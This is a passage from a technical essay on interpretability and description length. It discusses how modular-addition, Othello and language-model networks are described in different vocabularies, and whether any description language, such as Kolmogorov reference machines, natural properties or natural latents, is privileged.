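Neither paper explained how the hidden units carry out their part of the work. They described what goes into that layer and what comes out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the middle part for Pizza networks. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to sums near a certain angle, and those angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. The exact area is

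```
∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))
```

where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A line of calculus therefore replaces a list of several hundred units, each with its own angle. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum of rectangles differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. The error they could guarantee without trying every input was much larger, 48% to 70%, because they could not fully account for the way errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

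They also explained why the Clock formula fits this Pizza network's complete output better than the Pizza formula does, accounting for 98% of the variance against 86%. Most hidden units carry a weak second wave at twice their main frequency. That wave helps the correct answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then questioned whether networks learn the Clock. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the signals entering the hidden units form the same flat disc, and two dimensions explain more than 99% of their variance. They also found the two designs almost indistinguishable in a study of 703 trained networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does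 not arise naturally. If they are right, step 2 of the procedure above was wrong for almost three years in one of the most thoroughly studied networks in the field. The circles and frequencies were still right, so a vocabulary can be good even if the first program written in it is wrong.

A more abstract description covers all of these networks. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, each of which is called a coset. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks use an approximate version of this method. Each hidden unit is active for a set of answers that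 lie close together on its circle, an "approximate coset", and several frequencies together single out one answer. This works even when the modulus is prime and has no useful exact cosets. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a clear margin over the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

### Multiplying shuffles

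Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120, and the full "multiplication table" of these results has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the circle account to such groups. In their description, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call this a representation. Rotation by an angle is also a representation, so the Clock is a special case. Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and described their findings in terms of cosets. A typical coset here is the set of 24 shuffles that move the first card to the third place. A network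 can identify the combined shuffle by working out several cosets that contain it.

The vocabularies of cosets and representations overlap a good deal, although McCracken and colleagues treat the second study as a refutation of the claim that networks use representations for every group. One way to write a shuffle as a five-by-five matrix is to put a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves card j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row 3 and column 1 is then 1 for exactly the 24 shuffles in the coset just described. A hidden unit that detects this coset therefore also reads one entry of the matrix, and both descriptions of it are true.

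The two accounts still differ on what the network does next. In one it multiplies whole matrices, and in the other it checks membership of cosets. These are different procedures, just as the Clock and the Pizza are different procedures on the same circles. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets describe networks trained on any group. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition, which has very little structure, and from Stander's work on shuffles, which have a great deal, but they did not test the groups in between.

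### How language models add

Language models learn to add from text, and two accounts of how they add seem to contradict each other. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024), the answer comes from a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each react to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds to results between 4 and 6 and raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a single procedure that resembles the Clock. The model stores each number as a point on a helix, which combines several circles with a coordinate that grows with the number. Layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it.

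The helix has only nine parameters, yet at some layers it fits the model's hidden states better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models they examined.

These could be the same neurons in two vocabularies. Take a hidden unit that computes

```
ReLU( cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.5 )
```

where s is the sum. For sums ending in 5 its value is 0.5, and for sums ending in 4 or 6 it is 0.31. For all others it is zero. One researcher could call this a heuristic, "fires when the last digit is 4, 5 or 6". Another could call it one piece of a rotation on a circle with ten positions. McCracken and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks that do modular addition, where every hidden unit that computes a wave is active exactly on a set of neighbouring answers.

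So a long list of heuristics doesn't show that the mechanism needs a long description. Several hundred units in a Pizza network also looked like separate detectors until Yip and colleagues recognised them as rectangles under one curve. We can measure whether the heuristics in a language model are pieces of a rotation or independent rules. If they are pieces of a rotation, a formula should predict each neuron's range and strength from its position on the circle. Independent rules would each need their own entry, so the description would grow with the number of neurons.

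A clean helix for the sum in the later layers does not show how the network computed the sum either, since more than one mechanism could produce that helix. Similarly, the output of a Pizza network fits the Clock formula very well, although the network computes it differently.

Later work has moved towards combining the accounts. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into an algorithmic camp, a heuristic camp and a third line of work on how models represent numbers. It tries to connect them by following multi-digit addition layer by layer in LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. One of the studies it summarises found slow waves that represent a number's rough size and fast waves that represent whether it is odd or even. A model could then find a sum by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, and researchers could describe that process as either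 heuristics or waves.

The clearest causal test comes from a simpler setting, models trained on modular addition and subtraction in artificial languages (*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, 2026). Keeping only the average and five Fourier components of the hidden units preserved the models' solution, and the models needed those components to perform the task. The same components were not expected to explain how a model picks the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on order and not on a modular sum. A vocabulary that shortens the description of one mechanism may therefore be useless for another in the same network. In ordinary language models, the evidence fits one mechanism described in two vocabularies at least as well as it fits two rival mechanisms, but nobody has yet shown that the heuristics line up as the pieces of a rotation would.

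### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture each other's discs by enclosing them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the names of the moves, such as C4 or E6, and never the board. It learned to continue games with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

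To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's hidden state. The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, did little better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

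In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes became almost perfectly accurate.

| Labels for the discs | Probe | Lowest error in any layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
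| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4% | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. Write s = 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Let m be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Then

```
m = s × t        and        s = m × t
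```

The second equation follows from the first because t × t = 1. Each vocabulary can define the other's terms in the same way, as with "green" and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue".

The choice of vocabulary matters a lot for a linear probe. If the hidden state stores m, reading the colour requires multiplying m by t, and a weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs. Apart from the empty squares, this product is XOR, the same function that made parity so long when written as an OR of ANDs. A probe with an extra layer can do the multiplication. Two linear probes, one for Black's turns and one for White's, would also have worked, because t doesn't change within either group. A tiny program in any ordinary programming language could translate m into colour, but linear probes are too weak for the invariance theorem to apply.

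In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later asked how much of a probe's score could come from simple features of the input, and rechecked four well-known claims from probing studies, including one about Othello. Some held up, while the input text largely explained others. Li and colleagues had made a related comparison with their untrained network. In its best layer, the linear probe for colour was wrong on 26.7% of squares, compared with 20.4% in the trained network, so that probe may have detected little that the network had learned to compute.

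A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) makes the related objection that probes are prone to spurious correlations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello network contained a linear code for the board but did not use it to choose moves. The full-sized network does use its linear code. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to its hidden states, its predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. Some of its attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

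The better vocabulary still leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. From about the thirtieth move, the network often determines the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. It may have a second, simpler method for crowded boards, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did not identify one.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe individual neurons with decision trees. The trees used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the latest move, and which discs had just flipped. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons, but not for the other 1,135. Replacing the well-described neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high.

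Some of those failures may come from limiting the trees to four questions. Checking whether a move captures four discs in a row takes six conditions: the square must be empty, the next four discs must be the opponent's, and the one after that must be the player's own. Singh and colleagues say their trees could miss long rules like this, as well as quantities that vary continuously. The right vocabulary for the board did not include the terms needed to express these neurons' rules.

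### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Researchers who study large language models can't usually guess the right primitives from the task, so they often let a program look for them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions in another network's hidden state. It then rewrites each hidden state as

```
hidden state = a few dictionary directions, each with a strength  +  error
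```

In practice, a short list of entries does not specify each state exactly, and a considerable part of the model's behaviour can depend on the reconstruction error. OpenAI reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) that when reconstructed states replaced the real ones, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Yip and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 as evidence that sparse linear features do not fully capture the structure of the most advanced models.

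Some of the error may be structure that a better dictionary would capture. A dictionary of single directions has to list many points around a circle, even though two coordinates and a frequency describe the whole circle. If a language model stores numbers on circles, part of the error could be the gaps between those points. Another part may be stored detail that has no short description in any language, like the coin-toss labels. We can't tell from the size of the error how much of it is of each kind. If corrections count toward the length of the description, all of the error adds to that length until somebody finds the structure.

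Even an error-free dictionary would describe only the network's states, but the mechanism also includes the steps that turn one state into the next. In modular addition, researchers knew the features on both sides of the hidden layer in January 2023, but Yip and colleagues did not explain how the layer computes the output features from the input features until nearly two years later.

### A selected set of successes

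Linear probes fail on the Othello network in one vocabulary and succeed in another. This example is enough to refute the general rule that failing to find a short program shows a mechanism is irreducible, regardless of how anyone chose the example.

The examples are much weaker evidence of how often a new vocabulary will help. If it greatly shortened only one network mechanism in a hundred, researchers who tried several hundred would still have a few striking cases to publish, and most of the failures would go unreported. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, names grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated their measures of how a mechanism forms during training. That most complete demonstration therefore involves a one-layer network and a task that fits in one line of code. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis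 took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more circuits and larger ones.

Figures for a whole population of networks or neurons are more informative than single successes because they come closer to a detection rate. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency on its input side and its output side, as the integral requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 units, and 24 had more. In 78 of those 100, the angles also closely followed the predicted doubling at every frequency. So the account passed both checks in about half of the networks, even with the vocabulary already known and the task unchanged. Singh's figure for Othello is similar, at 913 of 2,048 neurons. Both figures come from networks far simpler than a language model.

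The successful vocabularies also each reflect a symmetry of the task, which may not be available elsewhere. Turning the dial of a clock changes every number but preserves how they add. Swapping the two colours in Othello, along with whose turn it is, leaves the legal moves unchanged. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg remark that, in hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are sensible for such a symmetric game. A researcher who knows a task's symmetries can guess at useful primitives before looking at the weights. Image recognition has a few symmetries. For example, a pedestrian who moves to the left of the picture is still a pedestrian. Nobody has a comparable list of symmetries for most of what a language model does, such as continuing a legal argument or a joke.

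## Whether any description language is privileged

If one description language were the right one, "irreducible" would have an absolute meaning. It would depend only on the length of the shortest program in that language, even if another language allowed a shorter one. By the invariance theorem, the choice of universal language matters less as objects grow, but a trained network has a fixed size, so the choice can still matter a lot.

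### What universality fixes

Kolmogorov asked only that the reference language be optimal. A language U is optimal if, for every other language V, there is a constant c such that no object's shortest program in U is more than c bits longer than its shortest program in V. Solomonoff's condition was stronger. In his sense, U is universal if for every V there is one fixed prefix v that makes U behave exactly like V:

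```
U(v followed by p) = V(p)      for every program p
```

Every universal language is optimal, by the proof of the invariance theorem, but some optimal languages are not universal. One example is made from a universal language by putting either 1 or 01 in front of each program, whichever makes the total length even. Every program in the new language has even length, so no fixed prefix can make it imitate a language that has programs of both odd and even length. The new language is still optimal, because its shortest programs are at most two bits longer than the original ones.

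Bauwens and colleagues proved that the stronger condition does not narrow the choice of complexity measure. For every optimal language D, there is a universal language that gives every string the same complexity as D does. If d is large enough, no shortest program in D begins with d zeros, because stating the number d and then the rest would be shorter. We can therefore redefine the programs that begin with d zeros to run whatever follows the zeros in some universal language. With enough zeros in front, none of the redefined programs is shorter than D's shortest program for the same string, so the modified language is universal and no complexity changes.

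A universal language can conveniently run programs written in other languages, but its universality doesn't determine how complex anything is. Every complexity is an even number in some universal languages and an odd number in others. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's custom of treating the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for any choice. A statement about one particular network's program length usually isn't such a theorem.

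One might also require that useful operations be cheap. That is easy to arrange for almost any operations one likes. Given a language U and a computable operation A, define a new language U′:

```
U′(1 followed by p) = U(p)
U′(0 followed by p) = A(U′(p))
```

No object's complexity rises by more than one bit, and applying A now takes at most one bit. Bauwens and colleagues extend this trick to build an optimal language in which a hundred operations of the user's choice take at most 10 bits each. They want such languages to prove theorems in combinatorics with small constants. But the hundred operations could equally be the mechanisms of a hundred networks that someone wants to call simple.

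Leonid Levin wrote in 1977 that the choice among natural measures would ideally change complexities by only a few bits, but that this would require a very explicit idea of "naturalness".

### The smallest machine

We can't choose a reference language just by looking for the smallest interpreter, because an interpreter's size depends on the language it is written in. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits in binary lambda calculus, and Bauwens and colleagues cite a universal combinator of his that takes 425 bits in combinatory logic. These figures come from different notations, so we can't use them to tell which machine is smaller. Counting a Turing machine's states and symbols has the same problem, because it relies on a third notation.

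A universal machine needs no prefix to run its own programs, so every universal machine has size zero when measured in its own language. This measure therefore ranks them all equally.

This tie hides a difference between machines. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a rigged one, U_bad. Let s be a string recording the results of a million coin tosses. U_bad prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and if the program starts with 1, it passes the rest to U_nice. U_bad can therefore run any program for U_nice with one extra bit. U_nice needs a prefix of about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the prefix has to contain s. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate, and that this could give each machine a weight without anyone choosing a standard.

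### Machines that simulate one another at random

Müller's construction is a random walk through the universal machines, starting from any of them. Fixing the first bit of a machine's input produces a new machine that reads the rest of the input. If the original machine is universal, at least one of the two possible bits produces another universal machine. The walk moves to that machine, or chooses between the two with equal probability if both are universal.

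From U_bad, the walk goes straight to U_nice. Getting from U_nice to U_bad takes a very long run of particular bits, which is extremely unlikely. If the fraction of time that the walk spends at each machine settled down to a fixed value μ(U), those values could serve as weights. The probability of a string s would then be an average over all universal machines,

```
P(s) = sum over U of  μ(U) × P_U(s)
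```

where P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s when its input is random. The complexity of s would be −log2 P(s), and nobody would have had to pick a language.

Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines. The proof builds an endless chain of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. M1 reads one bit and turns into a fixed universal machine U if the bit is 0, or into M2 if it is 1. M2 reads two bits and turns into U if both are 0, and otherwise into M3. In general, the ith machine reads i bits and goes to U only if all of them are 0. Every machine in the chain is universal, since it can always reach U, but the exits get rarer along the way. The probability that a walk starting at M1 never takes one is

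```
1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ...  ≈  0.289
```

So the walk has at least a 29% chance of never returning to M1. Since it can get from any universal machine to any other, the theory of random walks then implies that every machine's long-run share is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights. For example, suppose we choose a ten-bit string and a machine V, and allow only machines that switch to V's behaviour whenever that string appears in the input. The walk then keeps returning to V, which gets a weight of at least 1/1,024. Within such a set, machines that can simulate each other using short inputs have similar weights, as one would hope. But the weights depend on which string and which V we choose.

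Müller's second proof shows why a cleverer choice of set wouldn't help. If a set of machines has stable weights, we can rename the outputs of every machine in it, using the same computable rule to turn each string into another. The renamed set also has stable weights, carried over from the old ones, and is an equally natural choice. Any such renaming leaves the set of all universal machines unchanged. If that set had stable weights, each string would be exactly as probable as infinitely many others. All the probabilities would then be zero, which is impossible.

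Renaming of this kind happens whenever someone writes a physical object down as a string. Müller's example is a box of gas, where the file could list either positions or velocities first. Similarly, a file could list a network's weights layer by layer from either end. Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. His theorems cover only this construction, so the general conclusion is an extrapolation, but I find it hard to see how another method would avoid the problem. Allowing only simple renamings, such as reversing the order of the layers, and excluding one that swaps a particular network with a row of zeros would require a measure of how simple a renaming is, which again requires a language.

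Another approach averages over a fixed family of small machines, such as all Turing machines with a given alphabet and number of states, by counting how often they output each string. This replaces the choice of a language with the choice of a family. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* acknowledges that a stable definition needs a theory of what can count as a programming language, beyond the usual requirement that it can express every computation. Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar question of what can count as a basic property.

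### Grue, and a predicate that is true of everything

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the mid-twentieth century to challenge theories of induction. An object is grue if someone first examines it before, say, 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Grue seems a contrived mixture of a colour and a date to an English speaker, but green seems just as mixed to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words. For that person, an object is green if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The definitions are symmetrical, yet "All emeralds are green" is shorter in English than in the grue and bleen vocabulary.

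In this example, each vocabulary can define the other's words in one line, so switching between them changes program length by at most a few hundred bits. But a one-line difference matters for Goodman's worry, which was about which pattern to expect in emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

The philosopher David Lewis constructed a much more extreme predicate in 1983. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the best system of truths about the world, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with information. His argument that this requires a privileged vocabulary goes roughly as follows:

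1. A regularity is a law if it belongs to the best system.
2. How simple a system is depends on the vocabulary in which someone writes it.
3. For any system S, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in any other world.
4. If F may be a basic word, the whole of S follows from one axiom, "everything is F".
5. No system needs to be complicated, then, so the best system is the one with the most information, and it implies every truth.
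6. Every regularity would therefore be a law, including accidental ones, such as that everyone in a certain room is sitting down.
7. That is wrong, so F can't be an acceptable basic word.

Lewis's remedy was to require the axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties, which mark the real similarities between things. He thought physics discovers these properties and the laws together, and gave the "colours" of quarks as a possible example. Other properties are natural to a greater or lesser degree, and grue is less natural than blue.

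Step 4 uses the same trick as adding a one-letter primitive for a whole network. Counting the length of F's definition blocks the trick here too, since the definition has to spell out S. But that length depends on the base language, and someone could propose a base language that already contains F. Lewis wanted facts about the world to rule that language out. Steps 1 to 7 show that an account like his needs some restriction on vocabulary, but they don't show that the restriction has to come from the world. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the threat is less serious than Lewis thought and can be answered without natural properties.

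### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender gave the relativist reply in 2009. They agreed with Lewis that a system's simplicity depends on the choice of basic kinds, and argued that its information content and the balance between the two depend on it as well. They raised two objections to basing that choice on perfectly natural properties.

One problem with requiring laws to be stated in terms of perfectly natural properties is that nobody could tell whether scientists had found the real laws. Physicists could know every event in the history of the universe and construct the best possible system using fractional electric charge as a basic property. If fractional charge isn't perfectly natural, their system might not contain the real laws, and no observation would reveal the mistake. Bas van Fraassen described the reverse case, in which a scientist invents new basic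 concepts that make physics far simpler and more informative, but her theory doesn't count as an advance because they are the wrong concepts.

A defender can answer that scientists are fallible about everything, and that Lewis never required them to know the natural properties in advance. That seems a fair reply to ordinary scepticism. But a standard is of little use to someone who wants to find out whether a particular network has a short description if they can't tell when the standard is met.

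Their other objection is that a vocabulary limited to fundamental physics would make higher-level science, including most of biology, look hopelessly complicated. For example, an important hypothesis in thermodynamics is that the early universe had very low entropy. This takes one sentence to state in terms of entropy, but in terms of the positions and motions of particles it becomes an endless list of alternatives, one for each microscopic arrangement that has low entropy.

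Cohen and Callender prefer an account in which each science has its own basic predicates. In *Better Best Systems*, which criticises the account, Backmann and Reutlinger describe it as holding that a true generalisation is a law of a special science if it is an axiom or theorem of the best system relative to that science's predicates. There is a trivial best system relative to a vocabulary that contains Lewis's predicate F, but on this account that has no effect on the laws of chemistry.

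The dispute is still open. *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm, 2026) lists both the restriction to natural properties and the relative versions among current variants of the theory. Lewis's answer would be hard to apply to networks even if it were true. The vocabularies that allowed short descriptions of network mechanisms contained sines, cosets and a player's own discs. None of these is likely to be on a list of fundamental physical properties, and nobody has a measure of how natural each is.

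### Variables that any two observers can translate

John Wentworth and David Lorell look for privileged concepts in the statistics of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two things they can observe, X1 and X2. Each explains those observations with hidden variables of their own, called latents, and the two sets of latents may be completely different. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. There are two conditions:

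- **Mediation:** once the value of the latent is known, X1 carries no further information about X2.
- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X2 alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One approximate example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely. Once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

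The theorem assumes that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so whatever X1 and X2 have in common must pass through it. If Alice's latent can be determined from X1 alone and also from X2 alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, hers has to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. So, given that both latents satisfy mediation, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's exactly when hers is natural.

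The result is robust to small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch had more heads or tails. The two majorities nearly always agree, and knowing one leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in either batch.

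Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 each determine the same quantity with certainty and are independent given that quantity. Two bits that agree 90% of the time have no such quantity. If we use the first bit as the latent, knowing the second still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If we use a constant, which both bits determine, 0.53 bits of their shared information remain unexplained.

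Natural latents avoid Müller's renaming problem because their conditions depend only on probabilities, which don't change when a variable's values are renamed. For the same reason, the theorem puts no limit on the length of the translation between Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice records the temperature as one of a million values, and Bob records the same values under names he assigned at random. Each can work out the other's value, but the table needed to do so has a million entries and takes up almost 20 million bits. The two variables are equivalent under the theorem, but a program that is short in Alice's terms might need the whole table to work with Bob's names.

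For example, the two vocabularies for the Othello network carry the same information by Wentworth and Lorell's standard once you know whose turn it is, but a linear probe succeeded with only one of them. Natural latents may explain why different observers track the same quantities, but they don't select a language for writing programs about them. Alice and Bob also have to agree first on how to divide the world into X1 and X2.

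### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think many kinds of mind will tend to use natural latents, and they cite evidence that different networks end up with similar internal representations. If training kept leading to the same representation, that representation would be a good candidate for a privileged vocabulary. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from text and others from images.

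To test this, researchers give two networks the same inputs, such as pictures and their captions. Each network turns every input into a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A local measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one space are also among its nearest neighbours in the other. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs.

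Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Global similarity scores for unrelated networks rise roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks score higher by chance. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 pairs of layers to compare for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. The local measure, which compares each input's nearest neighbours, depends much less on width. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks share 1% of neighbours on average, however wide they are.

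Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculating the scores many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only scores above what shuffled data typically produce as similarity. After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances.

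Later papers disagree about how much convergence this correction removes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks converge globally as well as locally, coming to agree on a structure that links all the inputs. At both scales, the convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can make global convergence disappear, because it calibrates a maximum over layers, and concludes that the question remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

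All four papers are compatible with a modest kind of convergence, in which large networks increasingly agree on which inputs are similar. A shared description language would require more, because the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are directions, and many different arrangements of directions give the same nearest neighbours. Even complete agreement might reflect similar training data and objectives, to which earlier work partly attributes convergence. Strong convergence would still be useful in practice, because one dictionary could then serve many networks and its description length would be spread over all of them.

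### Stating the reference class

Even if no language is privileged, a claim of irreducibility can be precise if it specifies a reference class of languages. The class could be a list, such as Python and Haskell, but a list leaves out languages invented later. A better class, based on the invariance theorem, is every language that has an interpreter of at most C bits written in a base language A. The shortest program in any of these languages can be at most C bits shorter than the shortest program in A, so C is the claim's margin of error.

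A budget also covers languages that nobody has thought of. Sine, cosine and the rest of the vocabulary for modular addition would probably take no more than a few thousand bits to define in an ordinary programming language. A claim that a modular addition network was irreducible under a 10,000-bit budget would therefore have covered that vocabulary before anyone tried it, and finding a short description in it would have counted against the claim. Most DSLs also fit within the budget because their evaluators are short.

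The budget must be smaller than the network, because otherwise the class includes a language in which the whole network is a one-letter primitive. For ARC's 432-weight network, a budget of 100,000 bits would be far too large, but 1,000 bits might be small enough.

Such claims are easiest to support for memorised random data, because the researcher has to fix only A and C before tossing the coin. There are fewer than 2^(C+1) interpreters of at most C bits, so the class has fewer than 2^(C+1) languages, and the counting argument can cover all of them at once:

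```
n = N − C − 101
```

Suppose coin tosses determine 10,000 labels, and consider the class of description languages whose interpreters are at most 5,000 bits long. The probability that any language in this class has a program for the labels shorter than 4,899 bits is below 2^−100. This holds even for a language that someone designs after seeing the labels, provided its interpreter stays within the 5,000-bit limit.

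A failed search supports much less, because even an exhaustive one has to stop far below any realistic budget.

Two researchers may still prefer different base languages, but they can calculate a limit on how much that choice changes the length of a description. Müller shows that if A′ can run A with a prefix of c bits, and A can run another language with a prefix of at most C bits, then A′ can run that language with at most C + c bits. Suppose one researcher defines a class as the languages that A can run with a prefix of at most 5,000 bits, and the other has a lower bound of a million bits on the mechanism's description in A′. If an interpreter for A takes 2,000 bits in A′, then A′ can run every language in the class with at most 7,000 bits, so the mechanism needs at least 993,000 bits in each of them.

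## Whether vocabularies that people understand are a special standard

Every reference class needs a base language, and the obvious candidate is whatever people already understand, such as ordinary words, school mathematics, or a common programming language. There are three possible reasons to give this vocabulary special status. It might reflect the real structure of the world, it might match the concepts that networks learn, or it might be the right standard simply because people need to understand the system.

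The need to understand can justify the standard even if the other two reasons fail. Medicine sold in Denmark comes with a leaflet in Danish so that patients can read it, although Danish describes chemistry no better than Finnish does. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to rely on a network needs an account that its staff can follow, whether or not their concepts suit the network.

### The primitives of human concepts

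Measuring program length in the human vocabulary requires knowing that vocabulary's primitives. Psychologists have tried to find them by testing which rules people struggle to learn. For *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman showed people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw every member and non-member of an invented species on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then had to classify all the amoebas one by one.

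Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule and measured each by the length of its shortest formula in AND, OR and NOT, counting every mention of a feature. People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. Formula length, together with whether the species was the smaller or the larger group, explained about half of the variation in performance.

The idea came from a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins on six kinds of rule, each of which accepts four of the eight possible objects. People found rule I easiest, then II, then III, IV and V about equally hard, and VI hardest. Feldman's formula lengths reproduce this order exactly:

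| Rule | Accepts an object if | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Shortest with XOR added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | c is present and b absent, or c and a are both absent | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
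| VI | an even number of features are present | 10 | 10 | 3 |

But Feldman found his formulas with a heuristic search, and for two of the rules it missed a shorter one. Rule III, for example, needs only four mentions:

```
(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)
```

Rule III should be as easy as rule II by its true length, but people found it harder. So the exact match between length and difficulty depended partly on a failed search for short formulas. The broader trend across 41 kinds of rule may well hold after such corrections.

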